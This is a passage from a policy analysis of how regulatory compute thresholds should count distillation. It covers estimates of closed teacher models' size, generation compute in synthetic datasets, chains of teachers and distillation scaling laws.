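A regulator that sees only the final dataset can't count the answers the student's developer rejected, though the developer can if it kept a log. Anthropic describes one laboratory that sent Claude over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting its reasoning. Most failed, so they used compute without producing training data. The amount was trivial, but if a developer routinely keeps one answer in ten, an estimate based on the final dataset would miss 90% of the answers.

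Cleaning can also make the teacher process the same material twice, as when Zhipu had Claude clean reasoning that Claude had already written. Interconnects describes most distillation as roughly this kind of work, in which a developer uses many tokens to refine existing data into a few good ones. The size of the finished dataset is then a poor guide to how much the teacher generated.

### How well outsiders can estimate a model's size

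Three studies from 2026 estimate the size of closed models through their APIs. The first, *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, by Ellis, Wang and colleagues, estimates a model's hidden dimension, which is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model. It then uses this estimate and the delay before the first token of an answer to estimate the number of layers and parameters. In tests on 32 open models, whose real sizes are public, the estimates came within 53% of the true parameter count for models above 3 billion parameters.

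Li estimates the size of closed models from how many obscure facts they know. Better training can make a small model reason well, but a fact such as the founding year of a minor museum has to be stored in the parameters. Li asked models 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity and fitted a line to the scores of 93 open models. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. Li used this line to convert the scores of closed models into parameter counts.

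The line is so flat that a score five percentage points higher roughly doubles the estimated size. When Li left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the others, 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two. The 90% interval extends a factor of about 3.2 in either direction, so for GPT-5.5 it runs from 1.5 trillion to 15.1 trillion parameters.

Refusals also make a model look smaller than it is. Li's estimate for Claude Opus falls from about 1.6 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8. Li attributes the drop to more frequent refusals, not to a smaller model, and treats such figures as lower bounds.

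*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) instead estimates a model's size from how well it has memorized famous texts. Nikolić gave each model short fragments of 37 works, such as *Hamlet* and the US Constitution, and measured how often it predicted the next word correctly. For all 19 open models that use every parameter for each token, the size estimate was within a factor of two of the real size. For mixture-of-experts models, Nikolić claims only a lower bound. The bound was correct for all 16 tested, but it ranged from 11% to 86% of the real size.

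| Model | Nikolić, lower bound | Nikolić, unadjusted estimate | Li, estimate | Li, 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 433 billion | 866 billion | 1.6 trillion | 503 billion to 5.1 trillion |
| GPT-5.4 | 111 billion | 163 billion | 1.1 trillion | 334 billion to 3.4 trillion |
| GPT-4.1 | 111 billion | 122 billion | 2.2 trillion | 677 billion to 6.9 trillion |

Nikolić's lower bounds are consistent with Li's estimates. The unadjusted estimates, which Nikolić uses only to calculate the bounds, agree less well. The one for Claude Opus 4.6 is within Li's interval, but those for GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1 are far below it. For GPT-4.1, Li's estimate is 18 times Nikolić's. OpenAI hasn't published the real figure, so outsiders can't tell which is closer.

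Another drawback of both memory tests is that they mostly reflect total parameters, while generation compute depends on active ones. In Li's sample of mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters only 41%. The share of parameters that are active varies widely. Among the open models that Nikolić tested, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters for each token, about 4%, while one of Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 models uses 47 billion of 300 billion, about 16%.

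Claude Opus 4.6 was one of the two models whose reasoning Alibaba targeted. If its ratio is also between 4% and 16%, Li's interval allows about 19 billion to 800 billion active parameters, a 42-fold range. The assumed 20-fold range of 50 billion to 1 trillion is therefore not too wide. The timing method would be much more precise if it worked as well on commercial APIs as on the open models, but no one can confirm that without a published size.

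### When the error changes the legal class

The EU's 30% margin applies to the student's total, so a 20-fold uncertainty about the teacher can still fit within it. In the February example, the whole range of possible teacher sizes changes that total by only 2.5%, so the developer could pick any size in the range and stay well within the margin.

In the September example, a developer that guessed the teacher had 200 billion active parameters would report a total of 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP, and the margin would cover a true total of up to 9.2 × 10^24. If the teacher had a trillion active parameters, the true total would be 1.01 × 10^25, which is outside the margin and would put the student in a different legal class.

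The gap between the student's own compute and the threshold is more useful than the margin for deciding whether the law covers a model. The next table shows how much text a teacher with a trillion active parameters would have to generate to close that gap.

| Student's own compute (FLOP) | Distance to 10^25 (FLOP) | Tokens needed | Exchanges of 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | 4.5 trillion | 450 million |
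| 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1.85 trillion | 185 million |
| 9 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^24 | 500 billion | 50 million |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^23 | 50 billion | 5 million |

The largest campaign Anthropic has measured, Alibaba's with 151 million exchanges, would be enough only in the last two rows. A teacher with half as many active parameters would have to supply twice as much text. If the teacher had 100 billion active parameters, the student in the second row would need 18.5 trillion tokens from it, more than the student used for all its ordinary training.

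A developer can often determine its student's class without estimating the teacher's size, by using a deliberately high figure such as 2.4 trillion active parameters, which is 16% of the top of Li's interval for GPT-5.5. For the 80 billion tokens in the February example, this gives 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP and brings the total to 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP. If that total is below the threshold, a better estimate wouldn't change the result. The developer still needs a reliable count of the tokens the teacher processed, including hidden ones.

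This supports Casper and colleagues on generation compute. The estimates are poor, but for most student models they are good enough to tell whether the model is above the threshold. A developer that extracts text on Alibaba's scale may be an exception, and it is unlikely to submit a careful estimate if it used fraudulent accounts.

### Measurements from teachers that researchers ran themselves

Researchers who run an open teacher on their own chips can measure the resources it uses. In *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs*, Lambert and Luccioni (2026) measured energy use when a 32-billion-parameter teacher from the open OLMo 2 family was used to fine-tune students with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on instructions, mathematics and code. Every run used a single H100, and they recorded its power draw every half second, separately for each stage.

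The experiment compared three ways of training the student. In the first, the student trained on the text of new answers written by the teacher. In the second, it trained on soft labels from the teacher, with the teacher's 100 most likely tokens stored at each position. In the third, it trained on the original answers without a teacher.

| Student | Energy to generate text | Teacher's share of the total | Energy to produce soft labels | Teacher's share of the total |
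|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 10.6 kWh | 64% | 11.0 kWh | 65% |
| 7 billion | 10.6 kWh | 38% | 11.0 kWh | 39% |
| 13 billion | 10.6 kWh | 26% | 11.0 kWh | 26% |

The teacher's energy is the same in every row because it did the same work for each student. Its share falls because larger students take more energy to train.

These shares are far above the 2.5% in the February example because Lambert and Luccioni measured only fine-tuning. Their students had already gone through pre-training, which would have far exceeded everything in the table. At the average power draw they report, 10.6 kWh would run an H100 for about 16 hours, which is only about 6 × 10^19 FLOP even at the chip's peak speed. Training the European Commission's 3.8-billion-parameter example model takes over a thousand times as much compute. The teacher can therefore account for most of the compute in a distillation project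 but only a tiny part of the compute behind the finished student.

Energy is also a rough substitute for FLOP. For a single pass over the same tokens, the standard formulas would give the teacher 91%, 60% and 45% of the combined compute, well above its measured shares of the energy. A 13-billion-parameter student needs 13 times as many operations per token as a 1-billion-parameter one, but training it took only five to six times as much energy. Small models may use the chip less efficiently, and the students may have trained for different lengths of time, since each run stopped once the student no longer improved. A regulator estimating FLOP from electricity bills would have to allow for both.

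The energy used by the teacher didn't reliably produce better students. Lambert and Luccioni scored each student by the average share of the teacher's performance it retained on five benchmarks. Using the teacher's text raised the smallest student's score from 0.69 to 0.71 but increased total energy about 2.4 times. The 7-billion-parameter student scored 0.79 with the teacher's text and 0.90 without it. The study covers only one family of models and one type of chip, so other teachers and datasets might give different results.

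Students trained with a teacher needed slightly less energy for their own training, so the savings can offset the teacher's energy use if enough students share its work. For the 7-billion-parameter student, this takes about six runs on the same text. Dividing the 10.6 kWh equally among six runs lowers the teacher's share of each from 38% to about 9%. Lambert and Luccioni recommend reporting energy both with and without the teacher's work, and stating how often the developer reused it. The same advice would suit compute reports, but a customer of a closed API can't take these measurements because the provider owns the chips and the meter.

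### Why the teacher's training is harder to estimate

Lambert and Luccioni measured the teacher's inference, not its training, which is usually much larger. If a teacher trains on D tokens and generates T tokens for a student, the ratio is:

teacher training compute ÷ generation compute = (6 × parameters × D) ÷ (2 × parameters × T) = 3D ÷ T

The ratio of training compute to generation compute doesn't depend on the teacher's size, because the parameter count cancels out. If we assume the teacher trained on 20 trillion tokens, its training used 750 times as much compute as generating 80 billion tokens. For the 1.9 trillion tokens generated in the September example, the ratio is still about 32.

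The teacher's training compute still depends on its size. Training takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP at 50 billion active parameters and 1.2 × 10^26 at a trillion. If a rule counted all of this, the 70-billion-parameter student's total would be between 1.2 × 10^25 and 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. That whole range is above the EU's threshold, so uncertainty about the teacher's size wouldn't affect the student's legal class.

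A small student, such as the Commission's 3.8-billion-parameter model, would contribute almost nothing to a total that included the teacher's training compute, so its class would depend on whether the teacher's training passed 10^25 FLOP. With 20 trillion training tokens, a teacher would reach that threshold at about 83 billion active parameters. Li's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 yields a range of 19 billion to 800 billion active parameters. At the same token count, that puts its training compute between 2.3 × 10^24 and 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, a range that spans the threshold.

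An outsider would also have to guess the number of training tokens, which none of the three methods for estimating model size provides. Even the right number wouldn't be enough if the teacher had gone through extensive reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones. Interconnects points out that generating the attempts takes most of the compute in this kind of training, and the usual training formula leaves it out.

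## Whether attribution survives public datasets and chains of teachers

Every estimate so far started from a known teacher. A developer that trains on a public dataset often can't do this, because several models may have written the text and each may have learned from others. Attribution can fail because the teachers are unknown or, even when they are known, because there is no sensible rule for adding up their compute.

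### Seventeen teachers in one dataset

The preference dataset UltraFeedback is unusually well documented. To build it, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 instructions and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 then scored each answer and wrote a critique of it. The 255,864 answers average 305 tokens each, or about 78 million tokens in total.

Only three of the 17 models were closed (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Google's Bard), though Erben and colleagues describe many of the 17 as closed. The other 14, such as Llama 2, Falcon and Vicuna, were openly released, so anyone can look up their size.

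If all 17 models had a trillion active parameters, which is far too high for the open ones, generating the answers would have taken 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP. Grading them with GPT-4 probably took more, since it had to read every answer. Even ten times the generation estimate would be 1.6% of the EU's 10^23 FLOP threshold.

The teachers' training compute is much harder to trace. OpenAI and Google haven't published it for the three closed models, and "Bard" doesn't identify a specific model, because it was the name of a chatbot and Google changed the model behind it during 2023. An open model can also have its own teacher. Stanford's Alpaca, one of the 14, learned from an OpenAI model's answers.

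### What dataset makers record

To calculate the compute used to generate a public dataset, an outsider needs to know which model was used and how many tokens it produced, including discarded ones. Casper and colleagues complain that records are inconsistent, based on studies from 2019 and 2023. The records for more recent datasets vary widely.

FinePhrase, from the AI company Hugging Face, is among the easiest datasets to trace. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a small open model, SmolLM2, rewrote web pages as tables, tutorials, mathematics problems and question-and-answer lists. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for HuggingFaceFW/finephrase* lists the exact model version, source text and generation settings. SmolLM2 has 1.7 billion parameters, so generating the dataset's 486 billion tokens takes about 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP.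 If the model also read the 350-billion-token source once for each of the four formats, the total is about 6.4 × 10^21 FLOP.

Niklaus and colleagues also compare the chip time used to generate four synthetic datasets. The last two columns of the table, calculated from their figures, show the FLOP needed to generate the tokens and the most FLOP an H100 could perform in the reported hours.

| Dataset | Model that wrote it | Tokens | H100-hours | FLOP to write the tokens | FLOP at the chips' peak speed |
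|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmopedia | Mixtral 8x7B | 25 billion | Over 10,000 | 6.5 × 10^20 | Over 3.6 × 10^22 |
| SYNTH | A fine-tuned model | 80 billion | 4,000 | Depends on the model's size | 1.4 × 10^22 |
| REWIRE | Llama 3.3 70B | 400 billion | About 352,000 | 5.6 × 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| FinePhrase | SmolLM2 1.7B | 486 billion | About 14,700 | 1.7 × 10^21 | 5.3 × 10^22 |

Where both figures are available, the chips could have done over 20 times as much arithmetic as writing the tokens required. Reading the source text explains part of the gap, and the chips spent much of the remaining time waiting. An estimate based only on chip-hours and an assumed 20% utilization could therefore be several times too high. This hardly matters for the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, since even REWIRE's ceiling is only 13% of that.

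Discarded text is harder to account for because it isn't in the file. For one small dataset described in *SmolLM2*, Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues (2025) had Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B write 550,000 instructions with responses. They kept 36,000, or about one in 15, after removing contradictory instructions, wrong answers and overlaps with a test. An estimate based on the finished file alone would be about 15 times too low.

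It is also unclear where generating a dataset begins. Niklaus and colleagues generated over a trillion tokens across their experiments, more than twice as many as FinePhrase contains. Most of the compute may therefore have gone into finding the recipe, and a rule would have to specify whether that compute counts.

Other makers publish only some of the figures needed. NVIDIA reports how many of the roughly 30 million samples in its Llama-Nemotron dataset each model wrote. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model wrote 19.8 million and DeepSeek-R1 wrote 1.2 million. But samples differ in length, so these counts don't measure compute. If the Qwen model's answers averaged 1,000 tokens and R1's averaged 10,000, R1 would have used about three times as much compute while writing only 4% of the samples. The counts by model also total about 720,000 more than the counts by subject, perhaps because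 more than one model worked on some samples.

A token count isn't enough either without the size of the model that generated the tokens. The data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens for the AI company Arcee, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). A model with one billion active parameters would use 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP to generate them, and one with 70 billion would use 1.1 × 10^24. The EU's guidelines count this compute if the data isn't publicly accessible. The higher figure is 11% of the threshold.

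### Model-written text on ordinary web pages

A developer that avoids synthetic datasets will still get model-written text from the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studied 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive widely used for training. It estimates that in August 2026, 24% of pages contained text written or edited by a model, up from almost none before 2022. Since January 2025 the share has risen by about 8 percentage points a year.

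These estimates apply to groups of pages. Visokay and colleagues use two detectors and correct statistically for the detectors' errors, which works well for millions of pages but can't settle the origin of a single page. In a test on languages other than English, one detector found only 15% of the model-written text, so they used it only for English. They also estimate only whether a model was involved and don't identify which one.

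The share of pages doesn't give the share of tokens, because a page counts even if a model only edited it. Suppose a tenth of the tokens in a 10-trillion-token web dataset came from models. Generating that trillion tokens would take 2 × 10^22 FLOP if the models had 10 billion active parameters, and 2 × 10^24 if they had a trillion. The developer can't tell which figure applies, though neither reaches 10^25 FLOP alone.

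Model-written text is most common on sites with few links from other important sites, at 27.5% of pages, compared with 11.6% on the most central sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive. A developer could train on less of it by preferring central sites, but could avoid nearly all of it only by using pages collected before 2022. An attribution rule with no minimum amount of teaching would therefore cover almost every new model.

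### A chain of three generations

FinePhrase, a synthetic dataset written by SmolLM2, is part of a chain of teachers and students that anyone can trace through published papers. To turn SmolLM2 into an assistant, Ben Allal and colleagues fine-tuned it on conversations written by Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and tasks written by Qwen2.5-72B. They then trained it on UltraFeedback, so GPT-4 and the other models that contributed to that dataset are also its teachers. Niklaus and colleagues tested data like FinePhrase by training new models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, about half of them synthetic.

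| Model | Taught by | Own training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Not traced further | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Not traced further | 7.8 × 10^24, if it trained on 18 trillion tokens |
| The 17 models in UltraFeedback | Partly other models | Secret for three of them |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | All of the above | About 10^23 |
| A 1.2-billion-parameter test model | SmolLM2 | 1.5 × 10^20 |

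When Niklaus and colleagues compared small models from six families as writers of training data, SmolLM2's text produced the best students. They attribute this to the rewriting exercises in SmolLM2's fine-tuning data, which Qwen2.5-72B had written. So Qwen2.5-72B probably improved the students through SmolLM2, even though it wrote none of their training data.

Attribution also depends on which models count as teachers. Llama 3 70B wrote none of SmolLM2's main web text, but a program trained on its ratings selected much of that text as educational. Ratings from Llama models also influenced which code and mathematics were selected. If helping to select training data counts as teaching, the chain includes several more models.

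NVIDIA's datasets have led to wider chains of teachers. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) names two Alibaba models and two DeepSeek models as writers for science questions. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes another dataset, which includes Wikipedia articles revised by a Qwen model. NVIDIA released these datasets, and other developers trained on them. One of the DeepSeek writers, DeepSeek-V3, was itself trained on web pages that contained answers from OpenAI's models, so the chain probably starts earlier than NVIDIA's documentation shows.

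*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) used at least 1.1 trillion tokens of NVIDIA's synthetic text, repeated between two and six times. This made up about 3.8 trillion tokens of training, roughly a sixth of the total. Each repeat adds to the student's training compute, but the teachers generated the text only once. Generating all of it would have taken about 7 × 10^21 FLOP with Qwen3-30B, which has 3 billion active parameters, or about 8 × 10^22 FLOP with DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion.

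License terms can be easier to pass down such a chain than FLOP counts. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on another open model, explains that its developers used an NVIDIA dataset written by Qwen and DeepSeek models. Under the dataset's terms, anyone who releases a model trained on it must follow requirements in the Qwen and DeepSeek licenses. EngGPT2's developers took on obligations to companies whose models they may never have run. NVIDIA could pass on the terms just by naming the licenses, without knowing how much compute either company had used.

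### A general formula

Suppose that every developer does know its teachers and their compute. An attribution rule can then take this form:

student's total = own training compute + generation compute + the sum of (weight × teacher's total) over all teachers

The teacher's total includes the weighted training compute of its own teachers, so the formula applies recursively back to the start of the chain. A weight of zero ignores the teachers' training compute, and a weight of one attributes all of it to every student. The weight could also be the student's share of all the tokens the teacher ever served.

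In a chain of three models, A used 10^26 FLOP for its own training, B used 5 × 10^24 and learned from A, and C used 2 × 10^24 and learned from both. The table leaves out generation compute. Its figures for the share rule are based on the assumption that A served 10^15 tokens, of which B and C each received 10^11, and that B served 10^12 tokens, of which C received 10^11.

| Rule | B's total (FLOP) | C's total (FLOP) | What C's developer must know |
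|---|---|---|---|
| Weight zero | 5 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | Only its own compute |
| Weight one | 1.05 × 10^26 | 2.07 × 10^26 | The totals of A and B |
| Weight one, each ancestor once | 1.05 × 10^26 | 1.07 × 10^26 | The identity and own compute of every ancestor |
| Share of tokens served | 5.01 × 10^24 | 2.51 × 10^24 | The totals of A and B, and how many tokens each served |
| Chain cut at publication | 5 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | Whether the teachers' answers were public |

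The last row assumes that all the answers came from public datasets.

Under each of these rules, B and C are either well below the EU's 10^25 threshold or more than ten times above it. With a teacher as large as A, full inheritance works much like the rule that passes on a teacher's legal status, except that developers must also supply numbers that don't change the result.

An intermediate weight would change this. At one tenth, B's total is 1.5 × 10^25 and C's is 1.35 × 10^25, both above the EU threshold. At one twentieth, B's total is exactly 10^25 and C's is 7.5 × 10^24. One advantage of a fixed weight below one is that an ancestor's influence fades with each generation. But no evidence favors one tenth over one twentieth, because nobody can convert what a student learned into FLOP.

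### Counting an ancestor twice

Under full inheritance, C's total includes A's compute twice, once directly and once through B. The total is therefore 2.07 × 10^26 FLOP, although the three training runs together used only 1.07 × 10^26.

The error grows quickly. In a series where each model learns from all the earlier ones, the fourth model's reported total includes A's compute four times, the fifth's eight times and the tenth's 256 times. A alone would add over 2.5 × 10^28 FLOP to the tenth model's total. Real chains can come close to this pattern, because developers often mix old synthetic datasets with new ones.

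Counting each ancestor once corrects the arithmetic but requires much more information. Instead of a single total, each developer would have to pass on a list of ancestor models, giving the version of each and the compute used to train it, excluding its ancestors' compute. Versions matter because companies learn from one another's models. If B learned from A and the next version of A learns from B, a list of company names would be circular.

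Counting once also captures far too much. In the FinePhrase chain, it gives the 1.2-billion-parameter test model a total of at least 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, excluding GPT-4's compute. That is over 300,000 times the model's own training compute and more than four times the EU threshold. The total can never fall in later generations, so once a model above the threshold enters the ancestry, every descendant is above it too, including tiny models that a student might train for a class.

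That calculation requires thorough documentation. If Ben Allal and colleagues had written "various public sources" instead of naming their teachers, an outsider would have calculated a total of about 10^23 for SmolLM2. Full inheritance therefore rewards developers for keeping poor records and for buying text from sellers who don't check where it came from.

A developer could also hide a teacher by having another model rewrite the teacher's answers, as SmolLM2 rewrote web pages. Reading and rewriting 100 billion tokens with a 1.7-billion-parameter model takes about 7 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of A's training. The developer could then truthfully name the small model as the dataset's writer. To cover this case, a rule would have to count whoever wrote the source text as a teacher too, and the card would have to record where that text came from.

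### Shares of the tokens served

If B took 10^11 of the 10^15 tokens that A served, its share of A's training compute is one in 10,000, or only 10^22 FLOP. The shares of all A's users add up to one, and most of the compute goes to ordinary users who never train a model.

The rule produces some odd results. In the example, B adds 50 times as much to C's total as A does because B had so few other users, even though A took 20 times as much compute to train. This also makes the rule better at catching one kind of evasion, in which a company trains a teacher only to produce data for a single student. The student's share is then 100%, so it inherits all of the teacher's training compute.

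The company could get around this by having the teacher generate text that nobody needs. Suppose B has 100 billion active parameters and has generated 10^11 tokens, all for C. By generating another 9 × 10^11 tokens, B's owner would cut C's share from 100% to 10%. Generating the extra text would take 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP and remove about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP from C's total. A regulator could refuse to count tokens that no real customer received, but would then have to decide who counts as a real customer.

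The rule can't be applied to open teachers, because nobody knows how many tokens they have served. Anyone can download SmolLM2 and run it on a private machine. Public datasets cause another problem, because the teacher generates the text once and any number of developers can train on it. If a thousand developers each use all 10^11 tokens of a file, each could claim the same share of the teacher's training compute, and the shares would no longer add up to one. Dividing the share by the number of users would restore the sum, but every new download would then change the totals of existing models.

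### Cutting the chain at publication

The simplest rule for public datasets is to stop counting when the text becomes public. If B learned from A through a public dataset, none of A's compute counts toward B, or toward C through B. The EU's public-data exemption applies this rule to generation compute. Casper and colleagues' exemption for free resources also covers the compute used to train the models that produced them.

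This rule fits the evidence on documentation better than any rule that traces teachers. The developer only has to know whether the text was freely available when the developer obtained it, not who or what wrote UltraFeedback or a quarter of the web. It can usually save a dated copy of the download page as proof.

The rule covers developers that buy answers privately but not those that download the same answers. A buyer therefore has a reason to wait until somebody publishes the answers, or to publish its own. Counting anything a developer released in the six months before it began work on a model would limit self-publication. It wouldn't help if an unconnected company published the data, and a regulator would struggle to prove that two companies had coordinated.

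Cutting the chain also affects private links further down. Suppose A's answers were public when B trained on them, but C buys B's answers privately. Under a weight of one, C inherits B's total, which is now 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and reports 7 × 10^24. If C had bought A's answers directly, its total would be above 10^26. A developer that wants a strong teacher's knowledge could therefore keep its reported total low by choosing a supplier that had learned from that teacher through public data.

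### Merged models and existing weights

Erben and colleagues leave out the teachers' training, so they don't need a rule for chains of teachers. But they run into the same double counting when a developer combines the parameters of existing models.

Developers can combine models by merging them, for example by averaging their parameters. If the models share a base, Erben and colleagues count the base's training once and then add the training unique to each model. Suppose a base took 5 × 10^24 FLOP and a developer trained three specialists from it, using another 10^24 for each. Adding the three models' totals gives 1.8 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold, but counting the base once gives 8 × 10^24, which is below it. Likewise, when a developer averages several saved copies from a single training run, each copy adds only the training done since the previous one.

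A developer can also use existing models as the starting point for a new one, for example by combining several into a mixture-of-experts model. Erben and colleagues would count the compute of the largest model instead of the sum, because such a combination mostly draws on abilities the models already have. Ten models at 10^25 FLOP each would count as 10^25, not 10^26. They acknowledge that a developer could hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, and would reconsider the rule if there were evidence of this.

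The two rules can give different totals for the same models. If two models without a common base were each trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, averaging them gives a total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, while making them parts of a mixture-of-experts model gives 6 × 10^24. Averaging unrelated models rarely works well, so that case may be mostly theoretical, but a developer who could choose between the methods would have a reason to report the one with the lower total.

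Either rule could be extended to teachers. The merging rule corresponds to counting each ancestor once, which gives C 1.07 × 10^26 FLOP. Taking only the largest ancestor and adding C's own training gives 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP, about 5% less. Erben and colleagues don't suggest this second method for teachers, but in a chain it has the practical advantage that nobody would need a list of ancestors. B's developer would pass on only the compute of the largest training run in B's ancestry, and C's developer would compare that figure with A's. If both figures referred to the same model, taking the larger would still count that model only once.

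Counting only the largest teacher would still put the 1.2-billion-parameter test model above the EU threshold, at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer could also train a model on the outputs of ten teachers, each just below the threshold, and count the compute of only one. Developers using UltraFeedback would need one compute figure instead of 17, but the largest of the 17 is almost certainly GPT-4's, which OpenAI has never published.

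## Whether the teacher's compute predicts what the student can do

Even if OpenAI published GPT-4's training compute, a regulator would still need a reason to add it to the total for a student model trained on GPT-4's answers. Compute thresholds use training FLOP as a sign of what a model can do. The teacher's compute is therefore worth counting only if knowing it helps a regulator predict the student's abilities better than the student's own compute alone would.

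The teacher's compute probably has some connection to what the student can do, because more compute usually makes a better teacher and a better teacher usually gives better answers. But adding the teacher's FLOP to the student's requires the stronger assumption that a FLOP spent on the teacher is worth a fixed number of FLOP spent on the student, regardless of the student's size or what the teacher passed on.

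### Experiments that vary the teacher

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) measured how a student's performance depends on its teacher. They trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on between a few billion and 512 billion tokens. They know of no larger controlled study of distillation. By the usual formula, training even the largest model on the most tokens would have taken about 3.9 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 0.4% of the EU's 10^25 threshold.

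They judged each model by its loss, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. A loss of 2.3 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about one in ten. They trained each student on English web pages to match its teacher's soft labels, never the actual next token. This kept the effect of the teacher separate from the effect of the text.

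In some runs, six teachers with 198 million to 7.75 billion parameters taught students of many sizes. Each teacher trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest took around 1,500 times as much compute to train as the smallest.

In runs more useful for attribution, Busbridge and colleagues fixed the student's size and data and compared teachers trained with equal compute. Some teachers were large and had seen few tokens, while others were small and had seen many. The teachers' losses still differed, and the students' losses followed them. This held at four levels of teacher compute and for four student sizes. Once a teacher's loss was known, its size and number of training tokens did not improve the prediction of the student's loss.

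The quantity that matters is therefore the teacher's loss, which the teacher's training compute helps to predict. A regulator that could measure the loss directly wouldn't need to know the compute. For a closed model, though, outsiders usually can't measure the loss, because the API returns text without a full set of probabilities.

Busbridge and colleagues summarize their results in a formula, which has this general form:

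student's loss = teacher's loss + g × (A ÷ N^a + B ÷ D^b)^c

N is the number of parameters in the student and D is the number of tokens it trains on. A, B, a, b and c are constants fitted to the experiments. The factor g reflects how hard the teacher is to imitate, and it rises as the teacher improves. The formula matched the measured losses to within about 1%, including the losses of models stronger than those used to fit it.

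### When a better teacher makes a worse student

A better teacher lowers the formula's first term, the teacher's own loss, but raises g. The student benefits up to a point. Beyond that point, the student falls behind faster than the teacher improves, so the student's loss rises. Researchers call this the capacity gap.

In every case that Busbridge and colleagues examined, the student's probabilities differed more from the teacher's as the teacher got better. The reason is how well each model can learn, which depends on its training data as well as its size. A larger student can make use of a better teacher, so the best teacher for a small student may be a fairly weak one.

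The capacity gap is a problem for any rule that adds the teacher's compute to the student's. Suppose two identical students learn from different teachers, one of which took ten times as much compute to train. The student of that teacher always gets the higher total, even if it performs worse. Extra teacher compute can fail to improve a particular student or even make it worse, though the capacity gap probably doesn't produce many bad students in practice, because developers can test several teachers and drop those that are too strong.

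### What each way of counting gets wrong

To compare distillation with ordinary training, Busbridge and colleagues had to decide which compute to count toward the student. The four cases they considered correspond closely to attribution rules. The last column compares the student with a model of the same size that used the same amount of counted compute for ordinary training.

| Teacher's inference | Teacher's training | Case they had in mind | Result for the student |
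|---|---|---|---|
| Not counted | Not counted | The teacher's costs are spread over many uses | Better, up to a limit |
| Counted | Not counted | The teacher already exists | Better, up to a limit |
| Not counted | Counted | The developer trains a teacher and stores its soft labels for reuse | Always worse |
| Counted | Counted | The developer trains a teacher for one student | Always worse |

A student can be more capable than its compute total indicates if the rule for counting compute leaves out the teacher's training, so a model that should be above a threshold may fall below it. Counting all of that training overstates the student's capability and puts some models above the threshold that shouldn't be there. The amount that would accurately reflect the teacher's contribution is somewhere between zero and all of the teacher's training compute.

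The limit in the first two rows is a further complication. With enough data, ordinary training catches up with distillation and then overtakes it, because it can reach the best solution the model's size allows, while distillation can do so only with an ideal teacher. Larger students need more compute before ordinary training catches up. The same teacher can therefore be very useful for a briefly trained student but add nothing for one that has trained long enough.

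The student's size also limits what it can do, however much compute it inherits. The 3.8-billion-parameter student in the earlier examples has a teacher that took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. An ordinary model of the student's size would have to train on about 526 trillion tokens to use that much compute, and it would stop improving long before then because it is so small. Yet a rule that counts all of the teacher's compute puts the student in the same class as the teacher, which has 100 billion active parameters.

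These results also bear on the distillation loophole that Casper and colleagues worry about. A company that trained a huge teacher only to distill it would end up with a worse small model than if it had spent all the compute on training the small model directly. When a teacher serves just one student, the best teacher is only slightly larger than the student. With a budget of 10^25 FLOP or more, training the teacher should take at most about a third of the total, although this figure extrapolates far beyond the experiments. A company might still accept a worse model to stay below a threshold, and one that sells access to its teacher anyway has already spent much of the compute for that purpose.

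### Evidence from text

Unlike the students in these experiments, a model trained on text from an API usually learns without token probabilities, and it has normally learned from trillions of other tokens before this fine-tuning. The legal research institute LawAI notes that distillation traditionally often meant training on the teacher's probabilities, but that the term now also covers training on prompts and answers. It can also include using a strong model to judge a student's attempts during reinforcement learning. A grade contains much less information than an answer, but a rule of full inheritance would attribute the same teacher training compute in both cases.

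Text sampled from a teacher gives the same information as its probabilities but with more noise, so something like the capacity gap may well occur with text too. However, the fitted constants wouldn't apply to text, and loss on web pages poorly predicts whether a model can repair software.

In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) study a situation closer to that of an API customer. They trained students on records of stronger models completing long tasks, and tested them on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps. The records did not include the teachers' full reasoning. Some students were trained only on the teachers' actions, and others also on short summaries of the reasoning.

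| Student | Teacher | What the student received | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.6-27B | Actions | 7% | 18% |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3.6-27B | Actions | 12% | 25% |
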